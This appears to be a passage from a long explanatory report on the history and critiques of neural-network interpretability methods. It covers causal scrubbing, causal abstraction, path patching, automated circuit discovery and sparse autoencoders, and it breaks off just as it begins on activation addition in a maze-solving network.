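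If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one a component carries. Strongly correlated features cause a milder form of the problem. In the first hypothesis about the parenthesis checker, the team assigned a slightly wrong feature to two heads, and the hypothesis still scored 88%. They noted that this score alone would not have shown that anything was missing. They also warned that some false hypotheses can score well because ignoring a correlation sometimes improves the scrubbed model's performance.

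One commenter objected that average loss can miss large changes in a model's outputs. For example, if the right answer is always 0, a model that outputs sin(x) can have the same average loss as one that outputs cos(x). The commenter suggested also comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's. A co-author replied that this would catch some false hypotheses but not all, because a hypothesis can omit two components that cancel each other out. The comparison would also force researchers to explain random noise in the outputs, which they may not care about.

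A few months after the post, a member of the team wrote that their biggest regret about the research was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They would have taken a score like 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct. With the scores they had, they could not tell whether the explanations lacked only minor details or were too incomplete to be useful.

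## Causal scrubbing without a standard paper

The Redwood team doesn't appear to have published causal scrubbing in a journal or at a conference. *Causal scrubbing*, the main post of December 2022, includes a suggested citation that lists the AI Alignment Forum as the journal, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite the method as a 2022 work. The team expected to write a paper. When a forum commenter pointed out related academic research that the post didn't mention, one of the authors hoped that a forthcoming arXiv paper would correct the omission. None of the authors seems to have said publicly why that paper didn't appear.

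### The draft of November 2022

The PDF *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* is an early version of the posts, though it looks like a paper. Its web address is timestamped 4 November 2022. In the text, Chan and colleagues invite readers to apply by 8 November to REMIX, Redwood's interpretability programme, and call their work a sequence, the forum's word for a linked series of posts.

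The post also corrects two mistakes in the draft. In the draft, Chan and colleagues describe the method as ablating everything except the paths that the hypothesis marks as important, but it also swaps activations along those paths. The second mistake is in the draft's pseudocode. When it picks a replacement input for a node, it matches the next node's feature instead of the node's own. In the three-bit example, A's value could then come from any input with the same final answer, even one with a different first bit, so the correct hypothesis could fail.

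The authors also widened their claim about the method's scope. In the draft, they said it covered most of the hypotheses Redwood had come across in its own work. In *Causal scrubbing*, they said that, as far as they knew, it covered almost all the hypotheses interpretability researchers propose in practice. The post's acknowledgements add Neel Nanda to the people thanked for feedback, but they don't link anyone to a particular change.

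The main post leaves out the draft's most striking example of a false hypothesis that passes. A model receives a number and must guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. Half the inputs are in easy mode, where a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. The other half are in hard mode, where a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model does best by guessing in easy mode, which averages 0.5 points, and answering "I don't know" in hard mode, for an overall average of 0.25.

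Suppose a researcher claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with one on which, according to the hypothesis, the model gives the same output. For a hard input whose answer is 1, half the replacements are easy inputs on which the model guesses 1. The scrubbed model is therefore right half the time in hard mode and averages 5 points. In easy mode, half its guesses become "I don't know", which cuts the average to 0.25. The overall average rises from 0.25 to 2.625 because, under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing uses the right answers to select the replacements.

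Chan and colleagues proposed catching such cases with an adversarial game, which the main post only outlines. A challenger adds details to the hypothesis, and if an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. The researchers had no solution for a challenger who redraws the network as a graph that doesn't fit the original hypothesis. In the draft, they call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. The main post allows redrawing but doesn't repeat the warning.

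### Tests on graphs with known answers

In March 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and four co-authors posted *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the closest equivalent to a referee's report on the method. They built small artificial computations, so they knew for certain which hypotheses were true. Redwood gave them its software, training materials and computing time, and three of its researchers gave feedback.

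The method did well on Scheurer and colleagues' first task, in which a graph adds four random digits in a fixed order. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits. The correct hypothesis had a loss of zero, as did the one that only swapped the first two digits, because that swap doesn't change any of the running totals. Loss increased with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

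Causal scrubbing can fail to distinguish between two ways of computing the same result. In one example, a graph compared two positive numbers through their reciprocals (1/2 is greater than 1/5, so 2 is less than 5), but the hypothesis that it compared the numbers directly also had a loss of zero. The two methods always agree for positive numbers, but the reciprocal method gives the wrong answer for −2 and 5. An explanation can therefore pass on the test data and still be misleading about other inputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reworks this example and concludes that the problem necessarily follows from how causal scrubbing selects replacements.

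A commenter thought readers might take this too far. If a hypothesis treats a whole sorting procedure as one node, causal scrubbing can't show which sorting method the network uses. But if the hypothesis spells out the steps of one method and the network uses another, the test can correctly reject the hypothesis.

### A wrong hypothesis that recovers all the loss

The more serious problem in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* is cancellation, in which scrubbing improves a model's answers on some inputs and worsens them on others by the same amount. In the clearest example, a model has to add up a list of numbers. The last is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The model adds everything correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2.

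The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

| Real last number | Replacement | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2. With shuffled labels it is 6. Loss recovered is therefore (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 100%, even though the scrubbed model gives a different answer half the time.

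Changing the metric helps only partly. With squared error, scrubbing would raise the loss from 4 to 6, which reveals a problem. But the shuffled baseline would be about 55.5 for lists of four numbers, so the false hypothesis would still recover 96% of the loss.

Scheurer and colleagues' other example of cancellation is less convincing. The task is to report whether two bits differ, and the model always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit leaves the loss at 0.5. They count this as 100% recovered, but shuffling also gives 0.5, so the formula for recovered loss becomes 0 ÷ 0.

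They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would expose the cancellation, and taking particular care with models that perform poorly, because these have more room for improvements that offset the damage. Redwood researchers told them that they had also started to examine individual losses. One commenter had meant to object that the original post already covered cancellation, but checked and found that it didn't. In the draft, Chan and colleagues discuss a related case, in which helpful and harmful components within a model exactly cancel out, and expect it to be rare. That passage doesn't cover improvements on some inputs offsetting damage on others.

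In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's authors replied that causal scrubbing derives a prediction from a hypothesis, and that a false hypothesis can lead to true predictions. The author regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses. On this view, a bad score is still evidence against an explanation, but a good score doesn't establish it. The author had little sympathy for the complaint that the method is too strict, since a hypothesis that fails has led to a false prediction.

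Buck Shlegeris suggested a version of the adversarial game, in which a challenger adds claims to the hypothesis and the researchers keep the worst score. Another commenter proposed using the single worst replacement the hypothesis allows. Only the second idea works on the adding example. Extra claims can restrict which inputs causal scrubbing exchanges, but −1 still replaces +1 as often as +1 replaces −1, so the average error stays at 2. Always substituting +1 raises the average error to 3. The post's authors expected a worst-case score to handle their examples, but thought it might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

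As in the original post's comments, people disagreed about whether to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's. One side wanted to explain only a model's average performance, hoping to predict whether it would do well on new data. A critic answered that a circuit with no net effect on the current data might matter a great deal on the new data, so an explanation that left it out could lead to exactly the wrong prediction.

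### Stanford's causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been working on similar tests since 2020. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they first used an early form of causal abstraction to study how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another when negation is involved. They developed the theory in papers from 2021 and 2022. Neither Redwood's draft nor its main post cites this work. A forum commenter who raised it suspected that AI safety researchers were duplicating academic research. A Redwood author replied that the team knew the Stanford work well, considered it importantly different and had forgotten to cite it.

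Causal abstraction also matches a network with a simpler graph. Researchers run both on one input, then replace the value of a node in each with its value on another input. They call this an **interchange intervention**. If the explanation is right, both should still give the same output. In causal scrubbing, researchers intervene only on the network, and only with replacements that should leave its performance unchanged.

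In the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, a researcher listed four differences between the methods. Another commenter pointed out that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed three of them. The first researcher agreed that the methods were closer than they had seemed, but said the list had left out treeification, which copies shared nodes so that each path can run on a different input. The first researcher later co-wrote a longer comparison.

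The two methods can disagree when a researcher's explanation overstates what parts of a model do. In the three-bit model, A copies the first bit, B the second and C the third, and the answer is "yes" if the first or second bit is 1. Suppose a researcher claims that A, B and C each carry the whole input, and that the final node receives all three but computes the answer from A's copy. Causal scrubbing must then run A, B and C on the same input, so the network's output doesn't change and the hypothesis scores 100%.

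To test the same hypothesis with causal abstraction, a researcher could run the network on (0, 0, 0) but give B its value from (0, 1, 0). The network then outputs "yes". Under the hypothesis, the output should be "no" because A's copy is still (0, 0, 0), so the mismatch shows that the hypothesis is false. Causal abstraction also compares outputs one input at a time, which avoids the cancellation in the adding example. But causal scrubbing is stricter in another way, because treeification lets it combine values from more inputs than ordinary interchange interventions can.

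Geiger and co-authors give a formal account of causal scrubbing in the peer-reviewed paper *Causal Abstraction*. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received it in January 2023 and published it in May 2025, after a revision in December 2024. The paper includes a compact version of the scrubbing algorithm and classes the method as a form of ablation, which tests whether part of a network is sufficient for a behaviour. It does so because the simpler graph that represents the explanation only determines which inputs researchers may exchange. They never intervene on the graph itself, so a good score doesn't show that changing a variable in the explanation has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

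The paper's acknowledgements credit a reviewer, Sander Beckers, with improving the work during review, but don't specify whether this affected the section on causal scrubbing.

### Path patching and automated circuit discovery

Redwood researchers also produced a simpler method, **path patching**, which replaces activations along chosen paths through a network. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing post, described path patching with colleagues in a 2023 paper. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, path patching drops the requirement to explain what every node does. This was a natural simplification because Redwood's induction-head experiments had already tested mainly which paths mattered.

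It also makes the test less informative, because the test can then show that B matters but not which bit B carries. Resampling one component of the three-bit model at a time has the same limitation.

Another descendant, **automated circuit discovery** (ACDC), searches for the important connections instead of testing a list that researchers supply. It needs a dataset, a behaviour and a way to measure that behaviour. In the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, one of ACDC's authors wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired it, and that the two mostly suit different stages of a project because ACDC can produce a hypothesis that causal scrubbing can then test. Both are slow because a network has many connections for ACDC to check and even more paths for causal scrubbing to follow.

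That explanation answered a reader's question, and the author later reported that the ACDC paper now had an appendix on the subject. The appendix may have come from the forum exchange, but the author didn't say so. Earlier in the same thread, one participant had described an idea for an automated search, which would resample each component, keep those that affected performance most, and then repeat the process on the components that feed into them.

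### A test more often described than run

When the main post came out, the Redwood team expected causal scrubbing to play a big part in their future interpretability research, but they stopped doing such research a few months later. In the later review of *Causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris called the negative results its core contribution because they helped persuade the team to stop. These included the induction-head results and mediocre scores for a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 identifies which person a sentence refers to.

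Shlegeris thought the work had little influence on other researchers, and suggested several reasons. The method is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. Shlegeris also thought the field wasn't very focused on checking its explanations, and that Redwood had failed to convince many people that a poor score means an explanation is seriously wrong.

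The thread gives some support to the first reason. When readers asked for code, a team member advised them to write their own, since Redwood's software would probably be more trouble. One reader did so over a weekend. The team later released its software along with the REMIX teaching materials.

Another researcher replied to Shlegeris that the method had worked reasonably well on small models. This researcher had tested explanations of modular addition, the task in the grokking analysis, and found that they held up quite well. Two others had used the same kind of test to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. But the researcher agreed that consistently poor scores had discouraged people from adopting the method.

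*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) adapts causal scrubbing to a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. It tests the hypothesis that 11 of the network's internal channels depend only on where the cheese is. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze, either with the cheese in the same place or with no restriction on its position. They counted it as evidence for the hypothesis if the network's move probabilities changed less when the cheese was in the same place. This standard is easier to meet than Redwood's, since the channels could carry a good deal of other information and still pass. But comparing move probabilities directly can reveal changes that cancel out in an average loss.

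Surveys and reviews from 2025 and 2026 treat causal scrubbing as an established tool, though not always in the same way. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as a kind of ablation that needs fewer interventions than other methods because it allows only certain replacements. That may be true of the replacements it permits, but someone who reads only the survey might think causal scrubbing intervenes on just a few connections, when it intervenes on all of them at once.

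*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) loosens Redwood's one-to-one matching so that one node of an explanation can match a set of neurons or attention heads. The paper treats a large rise in loss as a sign that a hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect. This is safer than inferring from an unchanged loss that a hypothesis is correct, since the adding example shows that a false hypothesis can leave the loss unchanged.

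In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* named causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a proposed circuit really causes a behaviour. This suggests that causal scrubbing is better known than Shlegeris's review implies, but not necessarily that many researchers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. That measure differs from loss recovered, but it raises the same question that Redwood couldn't answer about its own scores, which is how much a partial explanation is worth.

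*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* comes closest to using the full test on recent models, but its authors used mean ablation instead. They acknowledge Redwood's objections to that method and point out a weakness in activation patching, which swaps activations between paired prompts. If both prompts in each pair are about the same city, the swaps can't reveal that the model needs to know the city. They hope later work will produce circuits that fully pass causal scrubbing.

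## Sparse autoencoders, from interim report to ICLR paper and after

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation that a researcher already has, but such explanations are hard to write, partly because a network's neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In December 2022, the same month as the causal scrubbing posts, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed using sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful parts of a network. In their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the method worked well on synthetic data but gave unclear results on a language model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had more success with language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which ICLR published in 2024.

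### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron is **polysemantic** if it responds to unrelated things. Anthropic researchers suggested in 2022 that such neurons arise because a model learns more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model tracks, such as whether the text is in German. The model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. A space can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, which is called **superposition**.

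Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. The model can space the features' directions evenly around a circle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 2, the two neurons have the values (2, 0). Feature 2 at the same strength gives (−1, 1.73), and feature 3 gives (−1, −1.73). The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither neuron represents a single feature.

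The overlap causes errors when features occur together. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so if feature 1 is present at strength 2, adding feature 2 at strength 2 lowers the value measured along feature 1's direction from 2 to 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that are absent most of the time.

### What the autoencoder computes

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) tries to find the feature directions from the activations alone. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a list of numbers, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the vector from the list. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, x is the activation vector and each row of the matrix M is a learned direction of length 1:

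c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Mx contains the dot product of x with every direction. The bias b was always negative in practice, so it works as a threshold that a feature's dot product must exceed. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list, c, gives the strength of each feature, and Mᵀc adds up the directions, each scaled by its feature's strength, to produce the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, which is a constant α times the sum of the numbers in c. The set of learned directions is called a dictionary.

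For the three features above, with the correct directions and a bias of zero, the results are:

| Features present | x | Mx | c | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2, at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

The autoencoder recovers a single feature exactly. When two are present, it picks the right two but reports half their strength.

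The penalty is needed because the same activation can have several descriptions. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, so (2, 0) is both 2f₁ and 3f₁ + f₂ + f₃. Both have a squared error of zero, but with α at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the one with a single feature.

The penalty also biases the strengths downwards. A commenter on the interim report gave the example of a single feature with a true strength of 2 and α set to 1. Reporting a strength of 2 gives a loss of 2, all from the penalty. Reporting 1.5 gives the minimum loss of 1.75, with 0.25 from squared error and 1.5 from the penalty. Some later designs avoid this bias by limiting how many features can be active instead of penalizing their strength.

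### Sparse coding before language models

The mathematics comes from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in the 1990s to study the visual cortex. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to a transformer, learning one dictionary for all layers of the residual stream. The interim report and the later paper cite a textbook by Wright and Ma for a proof that this kind of penalty can, under suitable conditions, recover the true directions.

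A forum post from June 2023, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, shows why features can be recovered. Suppose someone secretly picks three directions in three-dimensional space and reveals only points that each combine two of them. Every point then lies on one of three planes, and the secret directions are the lines where the planes meet. If the points could combine all three directions freely, they would fill the space instead of lying on the planes.

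### The interim report

Conjecture's researchers began with synthetic data so that they would know the true features. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, and generated data points that each combined about five of them, at strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others. The team also tried to make certain features occur together, but a commenter noticed that the procedure only gave them related frequencies. The presence of one feature did not change the probability that another was present, and an author agreed.

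To measure success, the team took each true direction, found the learned direction most similar to it, and averaged these similarities:

recovery = average over true features of (highest cosine similarity with any learned feature)

The maximum score is 1. In the two-dimensional example, a dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) has best matches of 1, 0.87 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.79. A wrong dictionary is much less likely to score this well in 256 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.06.

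The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true features, which slightly surprised the team because they had thought it might learn other directions that rebuilt the data just as well. It worked across a roughly tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. Reconstruction error alone was a poor guide to success, because with too small a penalty the autoencoder could rebuild the data accurately without finding the true features.

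With a language model, nobody knows the true features, so the team looked for other signs of a good dictionary. They tested three on the synthetic data and then applied them to the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia:

| Sign | Synthetic data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features, which never activate | appeared when the dictionary or penalty was too large | none, even with 102,400 features |
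| Changes in the two parts of the loss as the penalty varied | both flat where recovery was good | no clear best setting |
| Similarity between dictionaries of different sizes | peaked at the correct size | never above about 0.4 |

The last row is the most worrying, because two dictionaries that had both found the model's real features should largely agree, and these didn't. The report listed possible reasons, including too little training, noise in the activations, dictionaries that were still too small, and the model having no consistent features to find. Commenters added that the synthetic data was too easy, with only two features per dimension, and asked how closely it resembled real MLP activations. An author agreed that stronger interference between features was probably more realistic.

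The absence of dead features suggested that the small model might contain more than 100,000 features. The team called this evidence very weak and tentative, but warned that if the estimate was right, extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model. In a later review of the post, Sharkey regretted giving a number, because many readers took it too seriously despite the caveats.

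Sharkey's other main regret was a flaw in the loss. The team had divided the penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on the same set of strengths. This probably explains much of why the report found that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. A commenter had been suspicious of that pattern from the start and guessed that the loss might include such a division. An author confirmed that it did and defended the choice as practical. Sharkey later called it "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith, also known as Logan Riggs, with identifying the problem during work on the 2023 paper.

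### Replications in 2023

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge continued the work in early 2023 on a much smaller language model, according to the slides for their *Minor sparse coding update*. The model had a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP. This time the plots looked much more like the ones for synthetic data. In April, the accompanying post, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, very tentatively put the number of features in one layer at between 512 and 1,024. After labelling a sample, the team estimated that about 600 were easy to describe, including one that responded to the full stop after "Mr".

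Conjecture owned the original code, so other researchers could not run it, and by June its authors had left the company. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted that month, reproduced the synthetic-data result with public code. It also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Another June post applied sparse coding to small transformers, and a July post reported that sparse coding did better than alternatives on an automated test of interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues, whom Sharkey supervised, extended that test in their September preprint.

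Anthropic was working on the same method, as one of its researchers had mentioned in a comment on the interim report, and it published its own SAE paper soon after the preprint. In his review, Sharkey estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Conjecture had been criticized for its policy of publishing quick, rough results, and he took the two projects as partial support for that policy.

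### Automated interpretability scores

Cunningham and colleagues mostly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained their autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took under an hour on one graphics card. The interim report had raised the concern that autoencoders might need more compute than the model. Here they needed far less, although the models were small and the dictionaries modest in size.

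To compare thousands of features without reading examples of each, the team used a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons:

1. Measure how strongly the feature activates on each token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments with the highest activations and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 this description and ask it to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
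4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means the description predicted the activations perfectly, and 0 means it was no help. The paper reports the scores for the first five features in one layer's dictionary. The highest score, 0.57, was for a description of a feature that responds to the number 5 and more weakly to names and some nouns. A description about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and a vague one about actions scored −0.11. Many features had weak descriptions, so "highly interpretable" in the paper's title means interpretable relative to the alternatives.

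The alternatives were the individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, and two older statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. Neither can find more directions than the space has dimensions. In tests of 150 features per method, SAE features scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives.

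The authors suggest that the automated test may partly explain the decline. Features in late layers often make more sense in terms of the words they promote, but GPT-4 saw only the text that activated them. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it ran slowly and was given much less data than the autoencoders. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores, but SAE features still came out ahead. Limiting PCA and ICA to as many active directions as the SAE used narrowed the gap only slightly.

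In another result from the appendix, dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. High interpretability scores therefore don't show superposition, in which a layer contains more features than dimensions. The advantage of a larger dictionary is that it reconstructs more of the activation.

On MLP layers, the method found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons, but so many others were dead that a dictionary twice the size of the layer could have fewer live features than the layer had neurons.

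### Changing "Bob" to "Vanessa"

People or language models can describe a high-scoring feature, but the model it came from may not use it. Cunningham and colleagues ran a causal test on **indirect object identification** (IOI), a task that other researchers had already studied in GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. A second version of the sentence replaces Bob with Vanessa.

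The team ran Pythia-410M on both sentences and recorded the SAE features at one layer. They then ran the original sentence again and changed selected features to their values from the other one:

x′ = x + sum over selected features of (other strength − original strength) × direction

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the original sentence has feature 1 at strength 2 and the other sentence has feature 2 at strength 2. Changing both features subtracts 2f₁ from the original activation, (2, 0), and adds 2f₂. The result is (−1, 1.73), the other sentence's activation.

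The researchers measured how many features they had to change before the model's output resembled its output for the Vanessa sentence, using KL divergence to compare the two. They used automated circuit discovery, the search method inspired by causal scrubbing, to choose which features to change first, and averaged the results over 50 examples. SAE features required fewer changes than PCA directions for the same effect, and the total edit was smaller. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the sparsity seems to matter.

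Unlike PCA, the autoencoder does not fully reconstruct the activation, and the edit does not change the part it misses, which still comes from the Bob sentence. Changing every feature therefore still left some divergence, and the sparsest dictionaries left the most.

The paper also looks at a few features in detail. One in Pythia-70M activates on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the logit for "s", the letter that often follows one. Other apostrophe features cover contractions such as "I'll" and "don't". A feature that predicts closing parentheses depends on several features in earlier layers, which the team identified by removing them one at a time. The authors selected these examples, which therefore show that clear features exist but not how common they are.

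The dictionaries missed a substantial amount of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, equivalent to an increase in loss of 0.47. The forum announcement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, says that the method did not find all the features, and suggests that some information may not take the form of linear directions at all. The grokking network, for example, represents a number as a position on a circle, which takes two directions together.

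### What changed between September and October

arXiv's record for the preprint lists three versions, from 15 September, 19 September and 4 October 2023. The first and third differ in several ways:

| Part of the paper | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing gender information | a full section, and a claim in the abstract | absent |
| IOI test | restores the original answer in an altered sentence | changes the answer to that of another sentence, and measures the size of the edit |
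| Related work | a few mentions in the introduction | a separate section |

The deleted section of version 1 was about concept erasure, or removing information about one concept from a model's activations. The team had Pythia-410M predict the gender usually associated with a first name, then removed a single SAE feature. In early layers, this worsened the gender predictions more than LEACE, an established method, did, and it changed the model's predictions on other text less. The comparison was somewhat unfair to LEACE because LEACE is designed to stop any linear classifier from detecting the concept, while the test measured how badly the model itself did. The researchers had also chosen their features partly by how well removing them worked on a small set of such prompts.

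The authors don't seem to have explained publicly why they dropped these results. A co-author wrote in a LessWrong comment that the team was reframing section 4 to focus more on steering and editing activations. Section 4 of version 3 is the revised IOI test, which fits that description, but the comment doesn't mention any problem with the erasure experiment.

The origin of the related-work section is much clearer. A commenter on the announcement post pointed out that the paper lacked one and that most citations in its introduction were to other AI safety teams. The commenter listed seven papers on sparse networks, and an author thanked "Scott" and promised to add more background. Version 3 cites three of the seven and adds Scott Emmons to the acknowledgements.

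These changes probably didn't come from ICLR's reviewers, because version 3 dates from early October and ICLR normally sends out reviews in November. The arXiv text has not changed since, so it also predates any revisions the authors made in response to reviews. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on attributing model behaviour. The final version in ICLR's proceedings is by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). It has the same five authors as the preprint, but Robert Huben has moved from fourth to first. The ICLR abstract keeps version 3's claim about IOI and doesn't restore the erasure result.

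### Tests since publication

Researchers now use SAEs for many tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work on removing knowledge from models, finding features specific to one language and filtering training data. Its subtitle separates three questions that early work tended to treat together: whether SAEs recover a model's real features, whether people can interpret what the SAEs find, and whether the results are useful.

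Sharkey was already doubtful about the first question in his review of the interim report. He thought SAEs probably split features too finely and missed the ones that matter most to how the network functions. One of the posts that link to Conjecture's report supports this concern with a test on OthelloGPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers know which facts about the board to look for in this model, and the SAEs found only 9 of 180 such features.

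*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on the automated scores. It applied SAEs to transformers with random weights and found that the usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar to those for trained models, across model sizes and layers. One likely reason is that even a random network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can still find a feature for a particular word.

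Cunningham and colleagues had compared SAE features with random directions in a trained model, but not with SAE features from an untrained one. Their scores still show that SAEs find more describable directions than PCA does, but they are weaker evidence that those directions reflect something the model learned. This objection applies less to the causal tests and to the features they reported that respond to a whole context, such as medical or German text.

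In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) returned to the IOI task and compared SAEs with a stronger baseline than PCA. They used existing knowledge of the task to build a dictionary from labelled examples, which approximated, controlled and explained GPT-2's activations very well. SAEs also found interpretable features for the task but controlled the model less successfully. SAEs need no labels, so they can find features nobody thought to look for, but on this task the labelled dictionary works better when researchers already know what they want to change.

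The case against individual neurons has weakened too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at ICML 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a variety of tasks. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so SAEs need some other advantage to justify their use. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 results, which were strongest in the residual stream. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, and Cunningham and colleagues found its individual entries no more interpretable than random directions.

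## Activation addition as a forum post, 2023

Sparse autoencoders search a model's activations for meaningful directions. In 2023, another group of researchers tried a cruder method. They took the difference between a network's activations on two inputs, added it to the activations on a third input, and watched how the network's behaviour changed. They started with a small network that solves mazes and two months later did the same with GPT-2.

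### A vector that points to the corner

In a LessWrong post of 31 March 2023, Alex Turner described a vector that attracted a simulated mouse to the top right corner of its maze. The network controlling the mouse has 3.5 million parameters, and Turner's team later tested it with an adapted form of causal scrubbing. During training, the network earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the top right.

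Turner's team had already found a "cheese vector", described in a post on 11 March. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a point about halfway through the network. The resulting vector has 32,768 numbers. Subtracting it from the network's activations made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. The team computed the vector only once, with the mouse on its starting square, but it kept working as the mouse moved through the maze. On the starting square it was bound to work, because the subtraction gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese.

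For the top-right vector, Turner compared a maze with a copy that had an extra corridor leading to the top-right corner. Peli Grietzer, a colleague, had noticed that such corridors made the mouse more likely to head that way. Turner gave the idea a 30% chance of working on the first try, and it worked. The vector from one maze also worked in some others, and it could be combined with the cheese vector to produce both effects.

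The failures were harder to explain. Subtracting the top-right vector did not drive the mouse away from the corner, and adding the cheese vector did not attract it more strongly to cheese. Vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to odd places in larger ones, and very large multiples of the top-right vector ruined its choices. Turner showed results from individual mazes but gave no success rate over a large sample, so the post shows that the effect exists but not how reliable it is.

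Turner described the vectors as changing the network's motivation. A commenter suggested that the top-right vector might instead change what the network perceives. If the network already values going up and to the right, making it perceive an open path to the corner would have the same effect on its route as changing its motivation. Turner made the vector from two mazes that differed only in whether such a path existed, which fits this reading well.

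Turner nevertheless hoped that the same technique would work on language models. Researchers might record a model's activations on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice answers, subtract the second set from the first, and add the resulting "niceness vector" to later activations. Turner called this the algebraic value editing conjecture and had put the chance of something like it working in language models at 65%. In the post, Turner asked readers to make their own predictions, including whether the team would find vectors for love and for speaking French.

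### Two prompts and a subtraction

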